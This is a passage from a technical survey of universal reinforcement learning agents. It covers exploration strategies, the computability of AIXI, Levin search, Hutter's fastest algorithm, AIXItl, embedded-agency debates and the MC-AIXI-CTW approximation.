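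Like AIXI, BayesExp is uncomputable, but some uncomputable functions are harder to approximate than others. A function is *limit computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if there is no way to tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is not limit computable, because deciding whether two actions have exactly the same value can be too hard even for such a program. They expect the same of BayesExp. They avoid the problem by letting the agent choose actions that are only nearly the best, with an error that shrinks over time, so that it never has to recognise an exact tie. They prove that if there is a computable threshold $\varepsilon_t$ for which $H_t/(t\,\varepsilon_t)$ goes to zero, then a limit-computable agent of this kind is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. The same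 kind of approximation makes AIXI limit computable, so by this measure the exploration rule makes the agent no harder to compute. The result does not limit how long each decision takes.

### Thompson sampling acts on one hypothesis at a time

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933, and researchers later developed it for slot-machine problems. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies a variant of it to universal agents. The agent draws one environment at random, each with a probability equal to its current weight. It then does whatever would be best if that environment were the true one for an effective horizon, and draws again.

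The agent always seeks reward, with no separate exploration mode or measure of information. It explores because it sometimes draws a hypothesis under which the reward is somewhere it has not been. It commits to each hypothesis for a full horizon because many plans yield reward only when completed. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it might keep turning back halfway to a distant room.

The true environment keeps some positive weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes thoroughly familiar with the best policy. Whenever the agent draws a false hypothesis that predicts an even better result, it tests the prediction and finds it false. In the lever example, the agent draws a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion about once in a billion draws. With the same discount factor and threshold as before, it would take on the order of $10^{12}$ steps to pull the lever again.

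Leike and colleagues prove two results for countable classes of environments. The environments may be noisy and only partly visible to the agent, and some changes in them may be irreversible. The first result is that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value goes to zero. The second concerns *regret*, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. If the environment always allows the agent to recover from its mistakes, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The second result requires this assumption because an agent that chose the permanent hell on its first step adds a full point of regret at every step, even if it acts optimally from then on.

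Thompson sampling misses some quick ways to learn. Suppose only one of 100 doors leads to a reward, and a sign at the end of the corridor gives its number. The agent acts as if one sampled hypothesis were true, and each hypothesis already specifies the number, so the agent never goes to read the sign. Instead it tries the doors in random order, and on average it tries about 50 wrong ones before finding the reward. If it follows each hypothesis for an effective horizon of 459 steps, it spends more than 20,000 steps on wrong doors. BayesExp would walk to the sign, where it would gain 6.6 bits of information.

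BayesExp would also read a sign that lists the colours of the walls, even if the colours make no difference to reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) objects that explicit exploration strategies in general ignore where the reward is, and argues that an agent should explore more where reward is high and less where it is low. Thompson sampling does this, but only as a side effect of how it acts. The paper proposes a measure called exploration potential, which is roughly the agent's uncertainty about the value of the optimal policies, and so leaves out facts that don't affect reward.

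### Inq and the strong standard

Whenever BayesExp starts to explore, it gives up reward for a whole effective horizon, no matter how long it has been running. These phases become rare, so the average gap between its value and the best attainable value goes to zero, but the gap itself does not, because it returns with each phase. To meet the strong standard, an agent has to keep learning without ever being certain to give up a lot of reward.

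Inq, an agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced in 2019, meets this standard when its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. It does so by exploring at random times, and like BayesExp, it follows an information-seeking policy when it explores. It calculates the expected information gain from explorations of various durations, and is more likely to explore when there is more to gain. If its prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. If that probability has fallen to one in a million per step, the chance of any exploration in the next 459 steps is below 0.05 percent, so the expected loss is also small.

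Random exploration at a rate that simply falls with time is not enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by the same three researchers, considers an agent that takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. This agent explores infinitely often, but it may still miss something that is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to one, so on average it looks at the right moment only once. Inq's probability of exploring depends on what remains to be learned, so it doesn't fall just because time has passed without the agent looking.

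*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a more recent agent, AIQI, which keeps exploring at a constant rate and has no model of its environment. It uses a Bayesian mixture over predictors of its own returns to predict how much reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps after each possible action. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and otherwise it picks one at random.

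Kim and Lee prove that for any small $\varepsilon$, a designer can choose the settings so that AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable. No deterministic agent can do this for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. The theorem assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the correct predictor is among those the agent considers. This condition is demanding because the correct prediction depends on how the agent itself will behave. One way to meet it is with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. The drawback of AIQI's simplicity is that it never stops exploring. With $\tau = 0.01$, it picks one action in a hundred at random indefinitely.

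### Tests in small worlds

Orseau and colleagues tested the information-seeking agent in toy experiments in 2013. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter later built working approximations of AIXI, the knowledge-seeking agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling (*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2017). They ran these in gridworlds, which are square mazes of tiles.

The agent starts in the top left corner. It can move in four directions or stand still, and it sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. Some tiles are dispensers, which give 100 points with a fixed probability $\theta$. A dispenser looks exactly like an empty tile, so the agent has to stand on it, perhaps for a while, to find out. The best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest $\theta$ and stay there, which yields an average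 of $100\,\theta$ points per step.

The experimenters could not use the universal prior, and even a list of all possible mazes was too long. With only two kinds of tile, a maze of 6 by 6 tiles already has $2^{36}$ versions, about 70 billion. They therefore used two smaller sets of beliefs. In one, the agent knows everything about the maze except where the reward is, so a maze of 10 by 10 tiles gives it 100 hypotheses and at most 6.6 bits to learn. In the other, the agent is also unsure about the walls and the reward probabilities, and it keeps separate beliefs about each tile. Updating these separate beliefs takes far less computation, but they build in a good deal of knowledge about mazes.

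The agents also could not plan exactly, so they looked a limited number of steps ahead and estimated the value of each action by simulating random continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. Bad behaviour in such a test may therefore result from the planner rather than the exploration rule. Aslanides and colleagues describe the algorithms as models of rational behaviour, which they did not intend to be efficient, and the experiments as qualitative illustrations.

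The noise trap appears in practice. In one demonstration, a tile near a corner of the maze shows random observations and never gives a reward. The entropy-seeking agents get stuck on it and fail to explore the rest of the maze, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores normally.

A later experiment compared asymptotically optimal agents with a more cautious agent in a small world where some mistakes are permanent, and the cautious agent did better. Its designers had built it after proving that guaranteeing sufficient exploration is itself dangerous.

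### Why guaranteed exploration is dangerous

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that guaranteed exploration ends in destruction or incapacity for any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance.

The argument is similar to the one about the lever. Suppose a door in the corridor leads to a shredder. However much the agent has seen, its history is also consistent with an environment where the door leads, from today on, to the highest possible reward forever. A strongly optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must eventually go through the door there. Until it does, it can't tell the two environments apart, so it must also go through the door in the real one.

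This argument depends on Cohen, Catt and Hutter's "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value does not approach the maximum. An agent that receives nearly full reward forever has nothing better to look for. They add that, even without this assumption, the conclusion holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

The agent's destruction must also stay accessible. By their definition, this means the agent keeps finding itself in some recognisable situation where following a certain plan for a fixed number of steps would destroy it with at least some fixed probability. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 percent, and it will make infinitely many attempts. The agent can survive only if such situations stop occurring. An advanced agent in the real world that could not bring about its own destruction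 would have lost most of its abilities, so they call such an agent incapacitated.

Exploring at a constant rate leads to the same result more directly. If an agent with five possible actions acts at random 1 percent of the time, it will carry out any given sequence of three actions on average at least once in every 125 million opportunities, no matter how clear the evidence is that the sequence is fatal.

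Much of the research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic environment, where the agent can recover from any mistake. Theorems that depend on this assumption give little guidance on how to explore safely where it fails.

The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent may take to meet the danger. An agent that takes $10^{15}$ steps to return to a lever may also take $10^{15}$ steps to try the shredder, and no machine will run that long. But asymptotic optimality may take just as long to reach, so an agent that stops running before it meets the danger may also stop before it benefits from the guarantee. An information-seeking policy offers some protection, but it can avoid a trap only if it already has reason to think that an action leads into one. To remove the danger altogether, the agent must either start out knowing that some environments are impossible or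 learn about them from someone else.

### Learning from a mentor

Mentee, the cautious agent from the later experiment, explores only by handing control to a mentor, who may be a person, and observing what happens. Like Inq, it considers bursts of exploration of various lengths, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to start it. When it isn't exploring, it tries to maximise reward.

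Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of its asking for help goes to zero. In their test, the mentor was weak, and Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee can surpass a mentor by combining what it has seen more skilfully than the mentor does. However, it may never discover a reward behind a door that the mentor never opens, and the proof does not guarantee that it will. The agent with the golden handcuffs, which also leaves exploration to mentors, has the same limitation.

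Mentee still uses the rule to decide when to learn, but the mentor decides what it sees. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) goes further and removes reward maximisation. His agent treats its whole exchange with the world as a text to continue. Each hypothesis is a program that generates both sides of the exchange, and the agent acts by sampling from its current hypotheses' predictions of what comes next.

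For this to work, the agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose two equally likely programs make the same predictions about the world, but one goes left 90 percent of the time and the other goes right 90 percent of the time. If the agent goes left and counts that as evidence, the odds shift to nine to one in favour of the first program, although the agent has learned nothing about the world. Ortega's agent therefore updates its beliefs only on the world's responses.

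The agent learns from examples that the world provides. At certain points in the exchange, a biased coin determines whether the world supplies the next action, which the agent then observes, or the agent must supply it. The agent must choose how to continue without knowing which will happen. Because the coin does not depend on the right action, the examples the agent sees are representative of the cases it has to handle.

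Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's actions and the ones the world would have supplied is finite. If there is always one right action, this also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the true program has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ and the coin is fair. The expected number of mistakes over the agent's whole life is then at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69. If the agent instead acts nine times out of ten and sees an example one time in ten, the limit is nine times as high, about 624.

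This is a stronger kind of result than asymptotic optimality because it gives a number. However, Ortega states that it guarantees neither the highest reward nor safety, since it measures how closely the agent follows the examples, not the consequences of following them. One of the 69 mistakes could be fatal, and a bad example leads the agent to copy bad behaviour.

The guarantee also depends on how the examples are chosen. If they cover only the easy cases, or if the agent can tell beforehand whether it will have to act, then predicting the examples well no longer implies acting well. Two programs may agree on everything the agent has seen and still lead to different actions in a situation nobody has demonstrated. As Ortega points out, an agent can tell such programs apart only by taking an action for which they predict different outcomes, which an information-seeking agent does on purpose.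 The imitating agent does so only when its hypotheses predict that the demonstrator would.

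## Levin search, Hutter's fastest algorithm and AIXItl

The exploration rules above allocate the agent's actions but mostly ignore the limits on its computation. An agent on a real machine also needs a rule for dividing its processing steps among possible calculations. The simplest rules fix the shares before the agent has learned anything. Three of them come from the same theory as AIXI, which no machine can run.

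### Why AIXI has to be approximated

*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that no program can output AIXI's actions, whichever universal computer defines the prior. The proof supposes that such a program exists and builds an environment around a copy of it. This environment gives no reward while the agent does what the copy would do, and full reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI learns to predict the reward from its own policy, so it comes to expect almost none. But the environment is computable, so it has some positive prior weight, say one in a million, and its weight never falls below that because it predicts every observation correctly. AIXI can therefore always expect at least a millionth of full reward from acting differently from the copy. Eventually it expects less than that from continuing, so it does something the copy would not do, which contradicts the assumption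 that the copy reproduces AIXI's actions.

AIXI is not even limit computable. Leike and Hutter trace this to exact ties between actions and to Hutter's original definition of value for an endless life, which counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. If one button gives a full point and then the world ends, while another gives a hundredth of a point and then no more reward in a world that continues forever, the first button is worth zero under this definition, so the agent presses the second. For at least one universal computer, even a nearly optimal agent under this definition is not limit computable. If the definition instead counts every reward the agent receives, the agent presses the first button, and a nearly optimal version is limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that knowledge-seeking agents with a finite horizon also have nearly optimal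 versions that are limit computable.

Even then, it may be impossible to tell when the calculation has settled. In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, an agent chooses between two doors. The first gives half a point of reward per step from then on. The second gives a full point per step if a certain program eventually halts, and otherwise the environment ends. With a suitable prior, even an agent allowed to fall short of the best value by up to a ninth must choose the second door exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

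This difficulty comes from the prior. If the agent knew its environment's program, and that program always returned another observation, the agent could ignore everything beyond its effective horizon and calculate a nearly optimal action in finite time. But the universal mixture also contains programs that at some point stop returning observations, and no general method identifies them all. Hutter noted in 2003 that the approximation converges too slowly for direct practical use.

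### Levin search

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces Levin search, the oldest of the three schemes, with a choice between two algorithms. If nobody knows which will solve a problem faster, a computer can run both in parallel at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone, but running only the slower one might take a thousand times as long.

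Levin search does the same with all programs at once. It is named after Leonid Levin, who announced a universal search method in the 1970s. It can't divide time equally among infinitely many programs, so it gives a program of $\ell$ bits a $2^{-\ell}$ share of the time, which is also the program's weight under the universal prior. The shares add up to at most one as long as no program is the beginning of another. Most programs do not solve the problem, so the search checks each output and discards the wrong ones.

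If a program of $\ell$ bits needs $s$ steps to produce and check a solution, the search finds that solution in at most about $2^{\ell} s$ steps. A 10-bit solver that needs 1,000 steps gets one of every 1,024 search steps, so it finishes after about a million search steps. The table compares this solver with two longer, faster ones.

| Length of solver | Steps it needs | Share of time | Finished after |
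|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024,000 steps |
| 15 bits | 20 | 1 in 32,768 | 655,360 steps |
| 20 bits | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 steps |

If all three exist, the search stops at the 15-bit solver. An extra bit delays the search as much as a doubling of the running time, so the search stops at the solver with the smallest $\ell + \log_2 s$. If the time for checking is left out, this smallest sum is the *Levin complexity* of the solution, which is computable, unlike the length of the shortest program.

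A single processor can carry out the search in rounds. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a version in which the computer sets a time limit $T$, runs every program for up to its share of $T$, and doubles $T$ if none has succeeded. In the round with $T = 2^{20}$, the 10-bit solver gets 1,024 steps, which is enough. That round takes at most about a million steps, and all the earlier rounds together take at most another million.

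*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) discusses an even simpler schedule by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. It puts all programs in a list and runs the first at every second step, the second at every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The twentieth program gets about one step in a million, and the thousandth gets one step in $2^{1000}$. Yet Hutter points out that this schedule is at most a constant factor slower than Levin search, because a version of Levin search is on the list. If it is in position 1,000, the constant is $2^{1000}$, so a guarantee that ignores constant factors can hold for a schedule that is far too slow to use.

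Schmidhuber prefers a standard that takes the constants in the running time into account. In a *bias-optimal* search, each candidate's share of the total time is at most its prior probability, and the search finds any solver that needs no more than that share.

Levin search is practical only if answers can be checked quickly, as the factors of a number can. Hutter says that reinforcement learning does not fit this form. Checking a policy takes interaction time as well as computation. If a room gives a reward only on some visits, one successful visit does not show that a policy is good. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, describes a variant of Levin search that also counts the repeated trials needed to confirm that a policy is acceptable at a chosen confidence level. By a standard statistical bound, 185 trials are enough to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage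 points with 95 percent confidence. An agent with 100 actions left could not run that many trials on even one policy.

Hernández-Orallo also points out that the search may find a general policy, such as "learn from the examples", before it finds a specific solution to the task. The general policy may take much less computation to find, but the policy, rather than the search, then determines what to learn.

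Levin search does not learn from one problem to the next. After a million steps on one maze, it starts the next with the same share of time for each program. Later methods reduce this waste by reusing earlier solutions.

An agent's prior can also depend on running time. Schmidhuber's *Speed Prior* assumes that whatever computes the world has limited resources, so the total probability of all data that take more than $t$ steps to compute is at most proportional to $1/t$. A program can calculate the Speed Prior's predictions to any chosen accuracy, which is impossible with Solomonoff's prior. But an agent that uses the Speed Prior still needs a rule for dividing its own computing time.

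### Hutter's fastest algorithm

If the solver is 100 bits long, Levin search may take $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as long as the solver itself. Hutter's 2002 algorithm reduces this factor to 5. It only runs programs that it has proved correct, so it does not need to check their outputs.

The user supplies an input $x$ and a program $p^*$ that is correct but possibly slow. Three processes then run in parallel.

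- Process A gets 10 percent of the time and works through all possible proofs, from short to long. It looks for a proof that some program $p$ always gives the same output as $p^*$ and never takes longer than a bound $t_p$. It adds each such pair of program and bound to a list.
- Process B gets 10 percent and calculates what the bounds on the list amount to for the input $x$. It divides its time as in Levin search, with a share of $2^{-\ell(p)-\ell(t_p)}$ for each pair. The program with the lowest bound so far becomes the favourite.
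- Process C gets 80 percent and runs the favourite for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on. It switches to the current favourite at the start of each run. When a run produces a result, C prints it and ends all three processes.

The doubling keeps C from spending too long on a slow program while A and B are still looking for a better one. Hutter proves that for every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

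$$5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound. The factor of 5 comes from process C. The first run longer than $t_p(x)$ has at most $2t_p(x)$ steps, and all runs up to and including it add up to at most $4t_p(x)$. Since C has only 80 percent of the time, this takes $5t_p(x)$ in total. A larger share for C would bring the factor close to 4, at the price of larger constants, and Hutter could not reduce it further. Schmidhuber gives the factor as $1+\varepsilon$, which is lower than Hutter's paper proves. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) also gives it as 5.

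The two constants do not depend on the input:

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(\mathrm{proof})+1} \cdot O(\ell(\mathrm{proof})^2).$$

If the program and its bound together take 20 bits, $d_p$ is about 42 million. If the proof takes 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, $c_p$ is on the order of $10^{36}$. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would take about 32 billion years to run that many steps. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous".

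He illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two $n \times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a faster known method takes a multiple of $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knew whether any method took only a multiple of $n^2 \log n$. If one exists and can be proved to work and run that fast, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of 5 for large enough matrices, without being given the method. For any matrix that a real computer could handle, the constants in the algorithm's running time would outweigh the saving.

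Hutter's theorem compares his algorithm only with programs that have a proof of correctness and speed. This restriction also avoids a difficulty that Manuel Blum discovered. Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a longer one that is faster.

Hutter's algorithm responds to what it finds more than Levin search does, since it spends most of its time running the best program found so far. But the split of time between its three processes is fixed, and it starts each new input with an empty list, so it repeats the same search for proofs when given a second pair of matrices. It also needs an exact statement of the problem, and Hutter says that it does not help at all with poorly specified ones. An agent in an unknown world has no correct program $p^*$ to start from.

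### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. The suffix *tl* stands for a limit $t$ on computation time per cycle and a limit $l$ on program length.

Hutter first considered keeping the AIXI formula but including only environments that a program of at most $l$ bits can compute within $t$ steps. The agent would still have to work through every possible future up to the horizon. Hutter rejected this approach, using chess as an example. With $2^l$ times the computation, the agent would be better than any player that searches by brute force within time $t$, but such players are very poor.

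AIXItl searches through complete agents instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward its policy will earn up to the horizon. AIXItl runs all the candidates in every cycle and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without a further rule, the program that printed the highest rating for itself would always win. Hutter therefore requires that a program's rating never exceed the expected reward of its own policy under the universal prior, in any cycle and after any history. He also requires a proof of this, at most $l_P$ bits long, in a fixed system of formal logic.

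In the one-door corridor, staying is worth 50 points and looking behind the door is worth 74. If one program rates staying at 50 and another rates looking at 60, AIXItl follows the higher rating and opens the door. A program that rated staying at 80 would not be admitted, nor would one whose rating was too high after even a single improbable history. A program can always output a rating of zero if no estimate can be justified.

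No program can compute the exact expected reward, but a program can approach it from below by adding up the contributions of more and more hypotheses. So if the limits are large enough, some admissible programs have ratings as close as desired to the best attainable value.

The complete algorithm has nine steps.

1. Generate every string of $l_P$ bits, read each one as a proof, and keep the programs that some valid proof shows never to overrate themselves.
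2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that one that has not answered within $t$ steps of a cycle stops with a rating of zero and an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every program on the history, continuing its computation from the previous cycle.
6. Select the program with the highest rating.
7. Carry out its action.
8. Receive the next observation and reward.
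9. Begin the next cycle at step 5.

Hutter's Theorem 14 states that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program that stays within the limits $l$ and $t$ and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it never overrates itself. This means that AIXItl's rating is at least as high as the other program's after every history. The theorem also gives a setup time on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, since there are $2^{l_P}$ strings and checking one takes about $l_P^2$ steps. Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. AIXItl itself is a short program because it only has to store the three limits and a fixed set of instructions.

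With $l = 20$, $t = 1{,}000$ and $l_P = 100$, and ignoring constant factors, the setup takes about $10^{34}$ steps and each cycle takes about $10^9$. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the setup would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ years, after which the agent would act about once a second. If the agent ran for four billion cycles, the setup would take about $3 \times 10^{15}$ times as much computation as all the cycles combined.

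A proof about a useful program would be far longer than 100 bits, and the program would be far longer than 20 bits. Each additional bit of program length doubles the computation time of every later cycle.

| Limit on program length | Steps per cycle | Time per action at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $1.0 \times 10^{9}$ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days |
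| 60 bits | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 37,000 years |

### Why AIXItl does not settle what to learn

AIXItl gives every admitted program the same limit of $t$ steps in each cycle. A program that has rated itself zero for a billion cycles may still use up to $t$ steps in the next one. Hutter's theorem depends on this, because a program that fits the history badly now may be the best one later. Experience affects which program AIXItl selects, but AIXItl never shifts computation from useless programs to useful ones. In later proposals, agents choose computations by their expected value.

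AIXItl divides its interaction time much as AIXI does. Its ratings estimate reward under the universal prior, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXItl in the corridor too. The need for proofs adds another obstacle to exploring. Suppose looking behind the door is worth 74 points and staying is worth 50, but the programs within the limits can justify only 45 points for looking and 49 for staying. AIXItl then stays. This failure is plausible because calculating the value of looking requires working out what the agent would do after each thing it might see.

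Hutter lists this kind of problem among the limitations of AIXItl. It is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high ratings, and a program might find good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that a sophisticated policy can produce good actions without justifying them in some way, but he accepts that turning this justification into an estimate of expected reward in reasonable time may be impossible. There may also be efficient programs that AIXItl excludes because, although they never overrate themselves, no proof of this exists or every proof is longer than $l_P$ bits.

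Hutter's list also includes the difficulty of changing programs. AIXItl may follow a different program in every cycle, and each must be able to continue what another has started. He compares this to replacing a chess player mid-game, when the new player may not understand the position or the plan. Changing players between games is much easier. An agent that has given up reward to enter a room faces the same difficulty if a program with a different plan takes over at the door. Hutter expects little trouble in worlds that divide into separate episodes.

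Hutter accepts that the factor of $2^l$ is a known drawback of methods that run every program, and that the setup time makes the time bound less significant in practice. A cleverer way of choosing programs and proving their ratings might help, but he thinks removing the factor without giving up universality would almost certainly be very difficult.

His example of an encrypted message shows that a fact can take almost no interaction time to learn and still be out of reach for lack of computation time. A common encryption method uses a public number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the message. AIXI needs very little information beyond the public number, because a short program can find the primes and decrypt the message. That program is extremely slow, but AIXI has no limit on computation. AIXItl could in theory find the primes during its setup,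 but no practical setup time would be long enough.

Hutter grants that AIXItl may only have moved the problem of artificial intelligence to a different level. He still considers it progress to have reduced the problem to computational questions, though one of these is how to divide the computation.

### An agent that leaves out its own computing

Theorem 14 assumes that the agent's computation happens outside the world and that the agent affects the world only through its actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action cleanly separate the agent from its environment. A physical AIXItl would use electricity, give off heat and store its program in memory that others could read or damage.

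Critics have constructed games in which this matters. In one, a robot running AIXItl carries cargo worth \$1, and a second robot carries cargo worth \$100 and is willing to trade. The second robot cannot simulate anything as large as AIXItl, so it inspects the first eight registers of the first robot's memory and trades only if they contain a simple program that is certain to hand over the \$1. A short program written for the game wins the \$100 every time, but AIXItl can never put such a program in place, no matter how often it plays, because it controls only its output register.

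In another game, the payoffs depend directly on how much an agent thinks. Two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate. The first can try to exploit the second, which would give it 3 points and the second none, but working out how takes a lot of computation. The second agent defects whenever it notices the first agent's machine heating up, and then both get 1 point. The first agent does best to think little and take the 2 points. AIXItl cannot choose to think less, because it runs all its programs in every cycle, so its machine heats up and it gets 1 point.

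Defenders reply that the short program wins the trading game only because its author knew the rules, and that an agent that could rewrite its own code before it understood its world would probably break itself. The critics agree that no agent can win the first time it plays. But they argue that a learning agent should work out what the second robot wants after enough rounds, since it can read that robot's code, whereas AIXItl could not do what the robot wants even if it knew.

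Another reply is to connect AIXItl to its machine differently. A small outer program could save a copy of AIXItl, run AIXItl's output as a program on the whole machine until it halts, and then restore AIXItl from the copy. AIXItl could then pass the inspection. The proposal's author concedes that AIXItl would have no control over the copy and would not understand that it could die. This setup would not help in the heat game, because AIXItl would compute just as much between actions. The critics add that Hutter's theorem does not cover a physical AIXItl, however its output is connected.

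The two sides also disagree about whether AIXI could discover that it has a body. Defenders point out that some of its hypotheses contain a machine that behaves almost exactly like AIXI, and that evidence would favour those hypotheses. Critics answer that every hypothesis still treats AIXI's actions as input from outside. AIXI could then predict that the machine will be destroyed and still plan what to do afterwards, so it would see no reason to protect the machine in order to keep making decisions.

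Wyeth (2025) wrote in a post that he could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails when it is part of its own environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state the supposed failures exactly and prove that they occur. They focused on a variant of AIXI that applies the universal distribution to its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth describes the results as a surprising mixture of positive and negative.

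## MC-AIXI-CTW, a working approximation of AIXI

AIXItl keeps much of AIXI's generality, but its setup alone would take longer than any machine could run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) introduces MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that gives up much of that generality so that it can run on an ordinary workstation. It considers only a narrow class of environments and looks only a few steps ahead. The paper presents it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

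The agent has one component for each half of the AIXI formula. A predictor replaces the mixture over all programs, and a planner replaces the chain of maximums and sums.

### Predicting with context trees

The predictor uses *context-tree weighting* (CTW), an algorithm also used for data compression. The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts its next observation and reward one bit at a time from the most recent bits. A *prediction suffix tree* specifies which recent bits to use for each prediction. One such tree uses no past bits. Another uses the last bit and, if that bit is 0, also the bit before it. This second tree has three contexts and keeps separate counts for each.

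If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context so far, the tree predicts a one with probability

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

The estimate starts at one half, rises to three quarters after a single one, and falls to one quarter after a single zero.

The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$ instead of choosing one, and gives more weight to trees with shorter descriptions. If $D = 3$, the tree that ignores the past has a one-bit description and a weight of 1/2, while the tree with three contexts has a five-bit description and a weight of 1/32. This applies the idea of the universal prior to trees instead of programs.

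Even with a limit of five bits there are 458,330 trees, and with six there are about 210 billion. CTW computes the exact average without listing them. It stores one full tree and calculates a weighted probability for each node $n$:

$$P_w(n) = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\mathrm{KT}}(n) + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w(n0)\, P_w(n1).$$

The first term is the probability of the bits seen at the node, computed from its counts. The second covers all the ways of splitting the node by looking one bit deeper into the past. At the maximum depth, $P_w$ is $P_{\mathrm{KT}}$. The value at the root equals the average over all the trees. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to the maximum depth, so the work per bit grows in proportion to $D$.

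The agent keeps a separate context tree for each bit of its observation and reward. It uses its actions as context but does not predict them. The computation per cycle doesn't increase as the history grows, so the agent can run for millions of cycles.

The depth limit restricts what the agent can learn. Veness and colleagues prove that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the environment's rules are fixed, what happens next depends only on a limited number of recent cycles, and the context is deep enough to cover those cycles. A lever that starts working at some late date doesn't meet these conditions.

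### Planning by simulation

The largest game in the tests has $2^{26}$ combinations of action, observation and reward per step. Planning four steps ahead exhaustively would require checking about $2 \times 10^{31}$ sequences. The planner, ρUCT, samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

In each simulation, the planner chooses actions and the predictor generates possible responses from the environment. The planner stores the sampled histories in a search tree, with an average reward for each branch. When a simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds one new node, chooses the remaining actions at random up to the horizon, and then updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the planner returns the action with the highest average reward.

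Inside the tree, the planner first tries every action once. After that, at history $h$, it simulates the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C \sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after action $a$, $m$ is the number of steps left in the simulation, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $T$ counts visits, and the designer chooses the constant $C$. Suppose the planner has tried one action 90 times with a scaled average of 0.6 and another 10 times with a scaled average of 0.5. With $C = 1$, the scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the action tried less often gets the next simulation.

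This formula divides computation time, not interaction time. Unlike AIXItl, ρUCT shifts computation towards plans that have done well so far. It never rules out an action permanently, because the second term grows while that action is not being chosen.

### Learning inside a simulated future

A planner can account for the value of an experiment only if its simulated agent learns from the result. ρUCT meets this condition because, during each simulation, the predictor updates its context trees with the simulated observations as if they were real. It then reverses the updates to restore the original trees.

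The lever illustrates this effect. Staying in the corridor earns half a point per action, so with two actions left it is worth 1 point. If the agent has a single counter for the lever, its estimate of the chance that a pull pays starts at one half. Pulling first is then worth half a point plus the expected value of the second action. If the pull pays, the estimate rises to three quarters and the agent pulls again. If it fails, the agent returns to the corridor and earns half a point. Pulling first is therefore worth 1.125 points in total, which is more than staying. A planner that kept the estimate at one half throughout would value both plans at 1 point and assign no value to learning whether the lever pays.

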